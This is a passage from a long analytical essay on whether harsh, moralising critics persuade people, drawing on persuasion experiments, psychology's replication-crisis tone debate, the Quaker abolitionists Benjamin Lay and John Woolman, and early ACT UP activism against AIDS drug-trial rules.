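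### When moral arguments persuade

Moral arguments are not always the best way for a critic to persuade people to accept a new standard. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) gave people moral or practical arguments against their existing views on topics such as recycling. The moral case against recycling was more persuasive to people who already thought of recycling as a moral matter, while the practical case worked better on those who did not.

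People with moral convictions are generally harder to sway. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which people who saw their attitude as moral yielded less to group pressure and to persuasive arguments. But an argument about right and wrong is more likely to sway them than one about cost.

Critics who condemn colleagues often speak to people who don't yet see the issue as moral. If engineers see contaminated wells as a soil chemistry problem, for example, sampling data and cleanup costs should persuade them better than an appeal to conscience. That appeal should work better on a colleague who is already troubled by the wells.

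Moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise, even when they persuade. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022) reports three experiments in which 4,756 American adults read messages opposing either crime-surveillance technologies or hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people, but the moral ones also led them to see the issue in more moral terms and made them less willing to compromise. The non-moral messages led people to see the issue in less moral terms. Unwillingness to compromise may suit a campaigner who wants supporters to hold firm, but it is a problem for one who must later negotiate with the manufacturer.

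The results are compatible with Luttrell and colleagues' work, even though many of the participants had probably not thought about hiring algorithms in moral terms before. The studies made different comparisons, and a moral message can persuade such people more than no message but less than a practical one.

### Matching the audience's values

A critic who does make a moral argument can appeal to values that opponents hold, an approach called moral reframing. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed the idea, and *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reviews the research on it. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals usually defend the environment by talking about harm. Feinberg and Willer (2013) instead based the argument on pollution and the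 need for purity, and conservatives who read that version supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

In a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues (2022), conversations about abortion that drew on each person's own moral values increased support for abortion rights. But Day and colleagues (2014) changed people's attitudes only with appeals to conservative values, and several other teams found no effect. Feinberg and Willer think some of these messages failed to stir the right emotions or sounded wrong to their readers. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any failure.

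Few people use moral reframing without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked people to write something that would persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla gave 249 American liberals a choice of two ready-made messages for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one that appealed to conservative values, mostly because they expected it to work. Those who refused it said they wanted to be true to their own beliefs.

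Some harsh critics would probably give the same answer. Moral reframing lets them speak of right and wrong, but only in terms that matter to the listener, and a critic who thinks the listener's values are part of the problem may find this dishonest. The pesticide chemist could do it fairly easily, by telling the engineers that they have always taken pride in protecting their own town and that the wells belong to the town.

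### The people who are only watching

A critic whose real audience is onlookers can annoy her targets without hurting her cause, provided that the onlookers don't share the annoyance. In the speech experiment by Monin and colleagues, onlookers admired the refuser whom participants disliked. In the detective experiments, onlookers also preferred the refuser, but too weakly for the result to be reliable.

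Researchers on confrontation have rarely studied onlookers. All but two of the studies that Wood and colleagues combined looked at the person confronted. In a newer experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), which Wood and colleagues discuss separately, people who watched a White person object to bias against Mexican job candidates came to believe that others disapproved of such bias more strongly. When the bias was against Black candidates, Black onlookers drew the same conclusion but White onlookers did not.

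Moral criticism can also turn people against someone they might otherwise support. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), whose work Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla review, found that people supported a political candidate less after reading criticism that appealed to the readers' own moral values. The readers were judging someone else's conduct, so they could accept the criticism without thinking worse of themselves.

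Some onlookers are less detached. A young engineer at another pesticide firm is a bystander when the chemist accuses the plant's staff, but he does the same work. If he thinks the accusation applies to him too, he may react like those of Monin's participants who had already named a suspect.

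## Psychology's dispute over the tone of its critics

From about 2011, researchers who doubted many of psychology's published findings criticised colleagues in journal articles, on blogs and on social media. They usually named a paper and its authors. Colleagues they had not named often felt accused too, because they had used the same methods. Over the next decade psychologists changed how they work. This can't simply be credited to harsh critics, because much of the criticism was not harsh and the field had other reasons to change.

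### Why researchers doubted the findings

In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Few of his colleagues believed the result, but his methods were ordinary. In the same year Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how ordinary methods could produce such a result. Researchers who look at their data before deciding when to stop testing, which outcome to report and which conditions to drop can find a "significant" effect about 60% of the time when none exists, instead of the intended 5%.

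A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants to see whether the result recurs. When three psychologists repeated one of Bem's experiments and found no effect, the journal that had published his work rejected their paper because it did not publish replications. Episodes like this persuaded critics that the official channels would not correct mistakes.

The Open Science Collaboration published the largest test, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, in 2015. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. About a quarter of the effects in social psychology replicated,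 compared with half of those in cognitive psychology, the study of processes such as memory.

Those figures count a replication as successful only if it was statistically significant in the original direction. When the researchers pooled each original study with its replication, 68% of the effects remained significant, though that method assumes the original results were unbiased. A single failed replication may also have missed a real effect or differed from the original in a way that mattered. In 2016 the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued that the project had badly underestimated psychology's reliability.

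The project's teams were courteous. They asked the original authors for their materials, sent them the plans for comment, and usually deferred to them about which result to test. The report blamed incentives that favour novelty over replication and did not blame individuals. It still probably reduced confidence in the field more than any insult did.

### The quarrel over manners

Some of the replicators' opponents were ruder than the replicators. In 2012 a Belgian team failed to reproduce a well-known experiment by John Bargh, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Bargh suggested on his blog that the team was incompetent or ill-informed. In 2014 Simone Schnall, whose study of cleanliness and moral judgment had also failed to replicate, complained that replicators had treated her like a suspect with no right to a defence. One of them had called the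 result an "epic fail" on his blog, and later apologised. Gilbert took Schnall's side and called replicators "second-stringers" and "shameless little bullies".

Gilbert's first insult contained a testable claim, that weak researchers get weak results. The Open Science Collaboration had rated each replication team's experience and expertise, and these ratings were barely correlated with whether the replication succeeded (−0.10). The strength of the original evidence predicted success better.

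In September 2016 Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote a guest column for the association's magazine. A draft began circulating on Facebook and Twitter while the magazine was still editing it, according to the association's *Draft of Observer Column Sparks Strong Social Media Response*. Fiske complained of "uncurated, unfiltered trash-talk" and of "online vigilantes" who attacked people's careers as well as their research. She called critics "destructo-critics" and accused them of "methodological terrorism", the phrase that Discover reported caused the most anger.

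She mainly argued that fear was driving people out. She described graduate students abandoning academic careers, junior professors afraid to come up for tenure and senior ones retiring early. She named neither the critics nor their victims, because she thought personal smears were already damaging the field. This was consistent with that view, but readers could not check whether the critics had been abusive or had only made valid criticisms.

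The version Fiske published dropped the word "terrorism". The association's president, Susan Goldin-Meadow, wrote in an introduction that the column was not an attack on open science, the movement to make data and methods public.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the field's most persistent critics, replied on his blog in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016). He argued that Fiske was defending an unspoken rule that a finding counts as true once a journal has published it, so doubters had to meet a higher standard than its authors did. He pointed out that Fiske had edited a much-criticised paper claiming that hurricanes with women's names kill more people. He preferred open discussion to private or moderated criticism, though he disliked Twitter because its short messages encourage quarrels.

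Other critics argued that attention to manners protects bad findings, because a complaint about tone changes the subject from whether a result is true to whether someone was unkind. Such complaints also tend to favour senior people, who have more say over what counts as acceptable behaviour and more published work to defend.

Not all of Fiske's critics defended rudeness. Fiske had asked for restraint, and some of them objected that her own language was harsh. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *A new front in the statistics wars* (2016), called Fiske's comparison with terrorism "reprehensible" and wanted her to retract it. The same post discussed a plan by the biostatistician Jeff Leek, who thought that more sympathy for the pressures on researchers would reduce the vitriol.

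*There is no “tone” problem in psychology* (Yarkoni, 2016) argues that the field has too little bad behaviour to worry about, and that no field can expect to have none. In Yarkoni's view, Gilbert's insults did not show that older social psychologists were reactionaries, or even that Gilbert was a jerk. Reasonable people sometimes say things they regret, and colleagues can ignore unreasonable people. This is a fair warning against generalising from a few famous cases, but a count of insults is weak evidence of how many people kept quiet after seeing one.

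In *The Tone Debate*, Maarten Derksen, a historian and theorist of psychology, and Sarahanne Field describe the remedies psychologists tried. Some wrote codes of conduct for online discussion, others appealed to virtues such as humility, and others tried to change their own habits, for instance by learning to take criticism less personally. Some also questioned whether scientists should argue by attack and defence at all. Derksen and Field compare this with the seventeenth century, when Robert Boyle and his fellow experimenters also had to settle how gentlemen should disagree about facts. On their account, a dispute about tone is partly about what kind of person a scientist should be, and data about persuasion can't settle that part.

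### Amy Cuddy and power posing

Much of the argument concerned Amy Cuddy, a former student of Fiske's. In 2010 she, Dana Carney and Andy Yap reported that, in an experiment with 42 participants, people who held expansive postures for two minutes felt more powerful, took more risks and had higher testosterone and lower cortisol, a stress hormone. Her 2012 talk about it became one of the most popular ever recorded by TED, the conference organisation, and she later wrote a bestselling book.

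In 2015 a team led by Eva Ranehill repeated the experiment with 200 people. Participants again said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their behaviour changed. On their blog, Simmons and Simonsohn then published a critical analysis of the wider research, and Gelman and others wrote about it repeatedly. Strangers sent Cuddy abuse, and commenters mocked her. By the time Susan Dominus described the episode in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017, Cuddy had left her tenure-track post at Harvard.

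Carney and Cuddy responded to the same evidence in opposite ways. In September 2016 Carney announced that she no longer believed the effects were real, and listed faults in the original study, including its small sample and flexible analysis. Cuddy continued to defend the research, and in 2018 she and two colleagues published an analysis of 55 studies, concluding that posture does affect feelings, especially feelings of power.

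Hostility may have hardened Cuddy's position, since she received far more of it than Carney. But Cuddy also had a book, a public reputation and a different reading of the evidence, and Carney might have changed her mind however gently the critics had written. The episode shows that one critical argument can reach a person in several tones at once. Simmons and Simonsohn's practice was to send authors a draft before posting it, but they could not control what strangers did with the published version.

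### Researchers who stayed away

Harsh criticism can drive away people who agree with a reform movement. In 2015 Alison Ledgerwood and two colleagues pointed out that men wrote a disproportionate share of the posts in online discussions of better methods, and argued that the combative style put others off. In 2020 Kirstie Whitaker and Olivia Guest criticised what they called "bropenscience", meaning open science practised by people, often men, who condescend to newcomers and treat transparency as a contest.

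Mary Murphy and colleagues analysed 2,926 publications and found that largely separate groups of authors wrote about open science and about reproducibility, which concerns whether findings hold up. The abstracts on open science used more language about cooperation and helping others. Women were more often first or last author, the prestigious positions, on open science papers, and over time their share of those positions grew in that literature and shrank in the reproducibility literature.

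This finding fits the complaint that the combative part of the movement repelled women. But Murphy and colleagues measured the language of abstracts, not rudeness, and the two literatures also differ in subject, discipline and team size. Nobody has counted how many researchers left or stayed silent because of the tone, but Fiske's anecdotes and Ledgerwood's observations make it likely that some did.

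### What changed, and why

In 2023 Joel Ferguson and colleagues published a survey of authors in leading journals and doctoral students at top North American departments in economics, political science, psychology and sociology. Participants reported when they had first used an open-science practice, such as posting data or code or preregistering a study plan. By 2020, 87% had used at least one, up from 49% in 2010. Among participants, 88% supported posting data or code and 58% supported preregistration.

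Having used an open-science practice once is an easy standard to meet. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues instead checked random samples of psychology articles. About 2% of articles from 2014 to 2017 had openly available data, and 3% had a preregistration. By 2022 the figures were about 14% and 7%. Psychology has changed a great deal since 2011, but most of its articles still have neither open data nor a preregistration.

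Journal rules explain part of the change. At the start of 2014, *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles whose authors shared their data. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues found that the share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share in comparison journals barely changed. Authors in all these journals could read the same blogs and insults, so the general atmosphere can't explain the difference. The badge may not explain all of it either, since authors who already wanted to share data may have chosen that journal, and a later randomised trial at a medical journal found that offering badges had no noticeable effect.

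Other disciplines also changed without a quarrel as bitter as psychology's. The *American Economic Review* began requiring authors to post their data in 2005. Money also mattered. From 2013, a private foundation financed the Center for Open Science, which built free tools for sharing data and registering study plans and paid researchers to try preregistration. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began requiring the researchers it funds to submit data-sharing plans.

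Editors and funders had little reason to act until critics used simulations and failed replications to show that the old methods produced false results. Criticizing publicly and naming papers probably helped too, since journals had sometimes refused to print corrections. It is less clear that the rudeness added anything. Fear of humiliation on a blog may have made some authors check their work more carefully, but nobody measured this.

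### How audiences judge rude scientists

Experiments show more clearly how rudeness affects onlookers. In 2019 Lars König and Regina Jucks showed people an online debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. He might object to "a series of methodological mistakes" in the neutral version and to "really dumb" mistakes in the aggressive one. The speaker was either a scientist or a lobbyist, and in both cases viewers trusted him less and found his information less credible when he was aggressive.

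In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues tested whether such a loss of trust changes people's minds about the subject. They asked 222 trainee teachers in Germany to read one of two versions of a newspaper article in which two education researchers disagreed about a vocabulary program. Both versions gave the same arguments, but in one the reporter described the men as attacking each other, with phrases such as "retorted aggressively" in place of "replied".

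Readers of the hostile version rated the researchers lower on integrity (4.05 versus 4.76 on a seven-point scale), lower on benevolence by about the same amount, and only slightly lower on expertise. They were also much more likely to attribute the dispute to personal conflict. But they were just as willing to adopt the program (62 versus 63 on a hundred-point scale) and just as confident in their answer, and they thought no less of educational research in general.

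The experiment shows that onlookers can think less of quarrelling scientists and still weigh their arguments. But the two researchers were equally aggressive, so it doesn't show how a rude critic would fare against a polite opponent, which was often the situation in psychology.

Rudeness may make a message seem stronger. *Does being a jerk work* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) reports two studies of aggressive posts on science blogs. Readers liked the aggressive scientist less, but some analyses suggested that they thought more highly of the message. The researchers proposed that this was partly because the aggression surprised readers, who expect scientists to be calm.

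*Call them COVIDiots* (Chu, Yuan and Liu, 2021) found that an aggressive message could be slightly more persuasive than a neutral one. Early in the pandemic, 464 students at three American universities read a letter from a doctor urging people to stay at home. In the neutral version, the doctor hoped everyone would follow instructions based on science, while in the aggressive version the doctor blamed "stupidity and selfishness" for delays. Students who read the aggressive letter supported restrictions more strongly, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and were more willing to follow the advice. Each difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

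Students thought the aggressive letter was inappropriate for a doctor. Among those who felt similar to the writer, this judgment was associated with a greater sense of danger, as if they had concluded that a doctor must be alarmed to write like that. Among those who felt distant from the writer, it was associated mainly with dislike. How much students liked the writer did not predict whether they would comply. Similarly, people resented those who confronted them about bias but changed their answers anyway.

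The students were an easy audience because they already supported the restrictions, at 4.28 out of 5 on average, and the doctor was insulting other people. A psychologist reading that her own study is an "epic fail" is in a less comfortable position. Results also vary with the subject. In *It's Global Warming, Stupid* (Yuan and Lu, 2020), 423 people read a blog post about climate change, and the aggressive style provoked more reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. Liberals responded worse to it than conservatives did, even though American liberals are generally more worried about the climate, so people who agree with a critic's cause may still object to her tone.

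### Scientists who recommend policies

Many researchers fear that scientists can also lose an audience's trust just by saying what should be done. This is milder than moralising, because a recommendation need not blame anyone. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested this concern on 1,235 Americans. Each read a post by a fictional climate scientist, in one of six versions ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five versions and fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. It did not fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

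Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists have considerable freedom to advocate. The nuclear result suggests that the position a scientist takes matters more than whether they take one, but one exception among six messages can't show why readers objected to it.

Jon Agley and colleagues tested the effect of recommendations, not tone, in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, a 2023 trial with 1,526 American adults. Everyone saw a social media post reporting a real study of face masks, and half saw a version that also included the study's recommendations about what people should do. The researchers had predicted that the recommendations would reduce trust, but across the whole sample they found no such effect on trust in science or the credibility of the scientist.

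They did find a hint of a political split. When the post included the recommendations, liberals tended to trust its author more and conservatives less. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and by the time of the trial in September 2022, Americans had been arguing about masks along party lines for two years.

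## Two Quaker opponents of slavery: Benjamin Lay and John Woolman

Psychology's critics wrote in so many tones that it is hard to say what any one tone achieved. The tones of two Quakers who opposed slavery in colonial Pennsylvania and New Jersey are easier to tell apart. In the 1730s Benjamin Lay denounced slaveholders in front of their congregations, and the Quakers expelled him. John Woolman reasoned with slaveholders in their homes twenty years later, and the Quakers appointed him to a committee to visit more of them. In 1758 the region's Quakers began to penalise members who traded in slaves, and in 1776 they required members to free all their slaves. Historians disagree about how much either man contributed to these changes.

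### How Quakers settled disputes

The Quakers, or Religious Society of Friends, were a Protestant movement that arose in England in the 1650s and settled Pennsylvania in the 1680s. Their local congregations, called monthly meetings, sent representatives to quarterly meetings and to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which set policy for the region. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Quakers (Religious Society of Friends)*, the same men often led both the Yearly Meeting and the colonial government. Quakers made decisions by talking until they reached a "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that they believed reflected God's will, rather than by majority vote. Members who defied the rules risked disownment, or formal expulsion, though they could still come to worship afterward.

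Soderlund (1985), in *Quakers and Slavery*, describes the options open to Quaker opponents of slavery. They could raise the matter in their local meeting, which usually passed it up to the Yearly Meeting. If the Yearly Meeting refused to act, they could accept its decision and keep quietly trying to persuade other members, or they could publish without permission and risk being disowned. A committee called the Overseers of the Press vetted members' writings and approved nothing against slavery before 1753. By the 1740s at least five of its seven members were slaveholders, according to the conference abstract *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026).

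By the time Lay arrived in Philadelphia, opponents had been petitioning for more than forty years and had won small concessions.

| Year | What the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Declined to consider a petition against the slave trade from four Quakers in Germantown |
| 1696 | Advised members not to encourage the import of slaves |
| 1716 | Cautioned members against buying imported slaves, while calling this "only caution and not Censure" |
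| 1719 | Prohibited members from importing Africans as slaves |
| 1738 | Publicly disclaimed Lay's book and conduct |
| 1754 | Sent members a letter condemning slavery |
| 1758 | Penalised members who bought or sold slaves, and appointed a committee to visit slaveholders |
| 1774 | Made buying or selling slaves grounds for disownment |
| 1776 | Required members to free everyone they held, or face disownment |

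### Lay's protests

Lay was an English Quaker, a former sailor who stood just over four feet tall. While keeping a shop in Barbados, he saw an enslaved man kill himself to escape another whipping. He moved to Philadelphia in 1732. Lay's biographer, the historian Marcus Rediker, describes his protests in Smithsonian magazine's *The "Quaker Comet" Was the Greatest Abolitionist You've Never Heard Of*. One winter Sunday, Lay stood outside a meetinghouse with one bare leg in the snow. When other Quakers worried about his health, he told them they felt nothing for the half-clothed slaves in their fields. When a slaveholder spoke in a meeting, Lay would jump up and shout, "There's another negro-master!" After members threw him out of one meeting, he lay down in the mud at the door so everyone had to step over him. Soderlund adds that he kidnapped a Quaker child to show the parents what African families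 suffered.

Lay's book, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, is dated 1737, but Rediker says Lay's friend Benjamin Franklin printed it in August 1738. An apostate is someone who has abandoned the faith. Lay called slaveholding "the greatest Sin in the World" and wanted Quakers to bar slaveholders from preaching. He also attacked individuals, comparing John Kinsey, the clerk who presided over the Yearly Meeting, to a beast from the Book of Revelation. The book was confrontational, moralising and uncivil. Lay never submitted it to the Overseers.

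In September 1738 Lay went to the Yearly Meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, with a military uniform and a sword hidden under his coat and a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice. He told the slaveholders that they might as well run their slaves through with a sword, then stabbed the book and spattered the people sitting nearby. Several men carried him out. The Yearly Meeting told Kinsey to announce publicly that Quakers took no responsibility for Lay or his book.

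Historians disagree about when the Quakers disowned Lay. Kaharas, in *Benjamin Lay*, places it soon after the Burlington protest. Angell, in *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, a review of Rediker's biography, places it in 1737. The official reason was the technicality that Quakers in Colchester, England, should never have given Lay the certificate that let him transfer his membership. Angell suspects that Lay's attacks on slaveholders had a lot to do with it.

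Tone was probably not the only reason for Lay's expulsion. In 1718 the Yearly Meeting had upheld the disownment of John Farmer, a visiting English Quaker who published against slavery and refused to be silent. Lay had broken the same rule about publishing. He was also known for disrupting meetings before slavery became his main subject, and the Colchester Quakers had disowned him twice in the 1720s. The leaders now told the public that Lay was "not of their religious Community", so he could no longer speak to Quakers as a recognised insider.

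### Woolman's visits

Woolman grew up in Burlington County, New Jersey, and was a teenager when Lay staged his protest. According to Kaharas, in *Some Considerations*, Woolman drafted an essay against slavery in 1746, when he was 26, but did not submit it to the Overseers until 1754. They approved the essay, *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*, and it reached more readers than any earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker. The Yearly Meeting's letter of the same year made very similar arguments, based mainly on the Golden Rule.

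Woolman also refused to benefit from enslaved labour. When he stayed with slaveholding Quakers in 1757, he paid the enslaved people who had served him. *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, from Quakers in the World, calls this a tactful way of embarrassing his hosts. He gave up sugar, rum and dyed cloth because of how they were made. In his journal he describes writing a will for an injured neighbour but leaving out the part that passed on a slave. He told the neighbour he could not in good conscience write it, and after they talked the neighbour agreed to free her.

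Woolman was courteous, but his message to slaveholders was severe. By his own account he spoke to them "freely and plainly", and he wrote that the habits of slaveholding made people "enemies to the cross of Christ". He recalled warning the Yearly Meeting in 1758 that God might answer further delay with terrible things. Like Lay, he told slaveholders that they were sinning, but he usually did so in private, and Kaharas notes that he took great care never to criticise other Quakers publicly or spitefully. Since both men moralised, comparing them is more useful for judging the effects of public accusation and insult than the effects of moralising.

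Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, was a friend of Lay's and an ally of Woolman's. He was one of the overseers who approved Woolman's essay, according to a presentation by the Annapolis Friends Meeting (2023). His own tracts combined scripture with accounts by explorers and slave traders. Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* lists the English antislavery lawyer Granville Sharp, the Methodist leader John Wesley and Queen Charlotte among the people he wrote to. The institute says his command of facts made his warnings persuasive.

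### The case for Lay

Rediker argues that Lay's confrontations made people talk about slavery when most took it for granted. His best evidence comes from Benjamin Rush, the Philadelphia physician and abolitionist who wrote Lay's first biography. Rush claimed that nearly every child in Pennsylvania had once known Lay's name. He thought Lay's severity had been necessary "to rouse the torpor" of the time, and that Benezet's gentleness would probably not have been enough.

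Soderlund thinks Lay's methods were wrong for a Quaker meeting but says he probably encouraged the opponents of slavery who took control of the Yearly Meeting in the early 1750s. Lay may also have made milder reformers look reasonable, as a radical flank sometimes does. Some Quakers kept visiting him at the cave near Philadelphia where he lived. When a visitor told him about the 1758 decision, he said, "I can now die in peace." He died the following February.

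However, Rush published his account in 1790, more than thirty years after Lay's death, when opposition to slavery had become respectable among Quakers. Lay's fame also doesn't show that he persuaded people, and Rediker concedes that it is hard to know how ordinary Quakers received the book, because they wrote down very little of the debate. The Yearly Meeting had been dealing with petitions about slavery since 1688, so Lay did not put the subject on the agenda and at most made it harder to avoid.

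### The case for Woolman

By 1758 Woolman was working with leaders who were willing to act. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* credits his speech there with ending the meeting's hesitation. Members then urged slaveholders to free the people they held and appointed a committee, including Woolman, to visit them at home. Twenty years later, by the journal's account, no slaveholder remained in the Yearly Meeting.

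*The Act of Manumission*, a student article by Sottile on Philadelphia, adds some evidence that the visits worked. The visitors concentrated on wealthy Quakers, who freed their slaves sooner than craftsmen did. But the two groups differed in other ways that might explain this. Under the 1758 decision, Quakers who bought or sold slaves could lose their positions in the church, and these positions mattered more to the wealthy. Craftsmen also depended more on each enslaved worker, and had less money to support the people they freed if they fell into need, as former owners were required to do.

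Persuasion did not work on everyone. Sottile reports that some of the remaining slaveholders arranged to be out when the committee called, or asked for more time to think. The Yearly Meeting eventually threatened to disown them, after Woolman's death in 1772.

Working within the meeting also had drawbacks. According to the publisher's summary of Soderlund's book, the reformers succeeded only after diluting their goals to win wider support. Later antislavery campaigners inherited a model that was gradual, paternalistic and segregationist. The compromise of 1758 let members keep the people they already held, many of whom remained enslaved for another 18 years.

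### War and new leaders

Soderlund's research suggests a third explanation, that the Yearly Meeting's leadership changed. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in the online post *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* (2024), reports that an estimated 70% of the Meeting's leaders owned slaves in 1681–1705, but only 10% did in 1754–1780. By comparison, fewer than 7% of Philadelphia families owned slaves between 1682 and 1705, according to Friends Journal's *Slavery in Pennsylvania*. The Meeting acted only by general agreement, so it was unlikely to ban slaveholding while most of its leaders owned slaves.

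Some of the change happened because people died. Robert Jordan, a slaveholding minister and one of Lay's chief opponents, died in 1742, and Kinsey died in 1750. Younger men who were more open to antislavery arguments replaced them. This turnover also helps explain the timing of Woolman's essay, since the Overseers had only just begun to approve writing against slavery.

The two percentages can't show why the new leaders owned fewer slaves. Some may have freed their slaves after listening to Woolman or Lay, while others may never have owned any. Quakers may also have started to choose leaders partly for their views on slavery. The figures are half a century apart, so they don't show when the decline happened. Rediker says that at least three of the four most powerful men in Philadelphia's meeting in the 1730s owned slaves, so much of the change among the most powerful leaders probably came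 after Lay's protest.

The historian Jack Marietta puts more weight on a crisis during the French and Indian War, which began in 1754. Britain wanted Pennsylvania to raise an army, and many Quakers gave up their seats in the colonial assembly because they could not support a war. In Marietta's account, reformers saw the war as God's punishment for worldliness and used the crisis to tighten discipline, including on slavery. The 1758 decision fits this account, because members began by recalling "the desolating calamities of war and bloodshed". Sottile adds that Quakers who had lost power in government had more reason to protect their standing in the church, even if it meant giving up the slave trade.

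Economic self-interest is a poor explanation for the Yearly Meeting's decision, because it restricted the slave trade just as the war was making the trade more useful. Many white servants enlisted, labour became scarce, and one Philadelphia merchant concluded that employers would have to rely more on slaves. The war better explains when the Meeting acted than why it acted against slavery. The 1754 essay and letter came before the worst of the crisis, and frightened Quakers might have repented of other sins if reformers had not already persuaded many of them that slavery was sinful.

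### The twenty years between

Lay protested twenty years before the 1758 decision, so he did not quickly win over the men who controlled the Yearly Meeting. They responded by expelling him. He may still have influenced the decision, because some of the people who heard him in the 1730s were leading the meeting by the 1750s. To establish that he did, historians would need evidence such as a letter or diary in which a reformer credited him. In his magazine article, Rediker relies mainly on Lay's fame as evidence.

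The gap also doesn't show that Lay set the cause back. His protest might have made antislavery views embarrassing for a time, but the Yearly Meeting had resisted stronger measures for decades before he arrived. The other American yearly meetings had also turned against slaveholding by the end of the 1770s, without anyone like Lay disrupting their sessions. But they are only a rough comparison because they were not independent of Philadelphia's, the most influential meeting in the colonies, and Woolman and Benezet campaigned among them too.

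If the delay counts against Lay, it counts even more against the polite petitioners, who began in 1688 and waited seventy years. Soderlund calls Lay "the wrong man at that time" and Woolman the right man in the 1750s, but she is judging the times as well as the men. Woolman probably would not have got his essay past the Overseers in 1738 either.

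## AIDS activists and medical researchers, 1987 to 1992

Unlike Lay, who never negotiated with the leaders he denounced, members of the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) sometimes denounced officials and met with them in the same month. The playwright Larry Kramer and others founded the group in New York in March 1987 to get experimental drugs to people with AIDS. By the end of 1992, American officials had made such drugs easier to obtain, and researchers had changed how they tested them. How much the harshness contributed is hard to say, because the activists also offered detailed proposals, and the White House, which was hostile to regulation, wanted some of the same changes.

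### Testing drugs on dying people

Since 1962, American law had required drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug worked, not just that it was safe. Companies first looked for a tolerable dose in a small group (Phase I), then for signs of benefit in a larger one (Phase II), and then tried to confirm the benefit in an even larger one (Phase III). According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), approval took ten years, while people lived an average of three years after an AIDS diagnosis. In 1988 the only approved drug against the virus was AZT, which had severe side effects and only delayed death.

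To learn whether a drug works, researchers usually assign participants at random to take either the drug or a placebo, an inactive copy. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking which. The trial that led to AZT's approval shows why researchers valued this method and why patients hated it. In 1986, researchers stopped the trial early because 19 of the 137 people taking a placebo had died, compared with one person in a group of similar size taking AZT. The result was convincing, and the FDA approved the drug about six months later, but the evidence consisted largely of deaths that AZT might have postponed.

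*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of AIDS research, describes how participants in AZT trials got round the rules. Some pooled their pills so that nobody would get only the placebo. In Miami, participants opened the capsules and tasted them, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, made the placebo bitter too, and some participants then had chemists test their pills. Researchers replied that blood tests had found few people on the placebo who were secretly taking AZT, and that such cheating would tend to make the drug look weaker than it was.

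Patients also objected to the rules about who could join drug trials. Researchers wanted participants who resembled one another and took no other drugs, so that any difference between the groups would come from the drug under test. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from an infection, but researchers turned him away from a trial because he had already tried another drug for it. He said the idea of clean data terrified him because it punished people who sought treatment early.

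Patients could legally get most experimental drugs only by joining a trial. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, argued that early access for everyone would slow or even halt the trials, since patients would have little reason to enrol. Martin Delaney, who ran Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatments, answered her in 1988 at a meeting of infectious disease specialists. He said that restricting access was already ruining the trials, because desperate people lied to get in, shared drugs and dropped out when they learned they were on the placebo. He argued that if patients could get the drugs elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

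### Calling officials murderers

In May 1988, the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci* (Kramer, 1988). Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which ran the government's main network of AIDS drug trials. Kramer called him a murderer, a monster and an "incompetent idiot", and compared him to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Like Lay's book, the letter was confrontational, moralising and uncivil.

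It also contained charges that readers could check. Congress had allocated $374 million for AIDS treatment research over four years. Kramer quoted a congressman who had found that 11 of the 24 drugs the institute itself ranked as high priorities were not yet in trials. Fauci had asked for 126 new staff and received 11, and Kramer accused him of hiding the shortage until a congressional committee questioned him about it.

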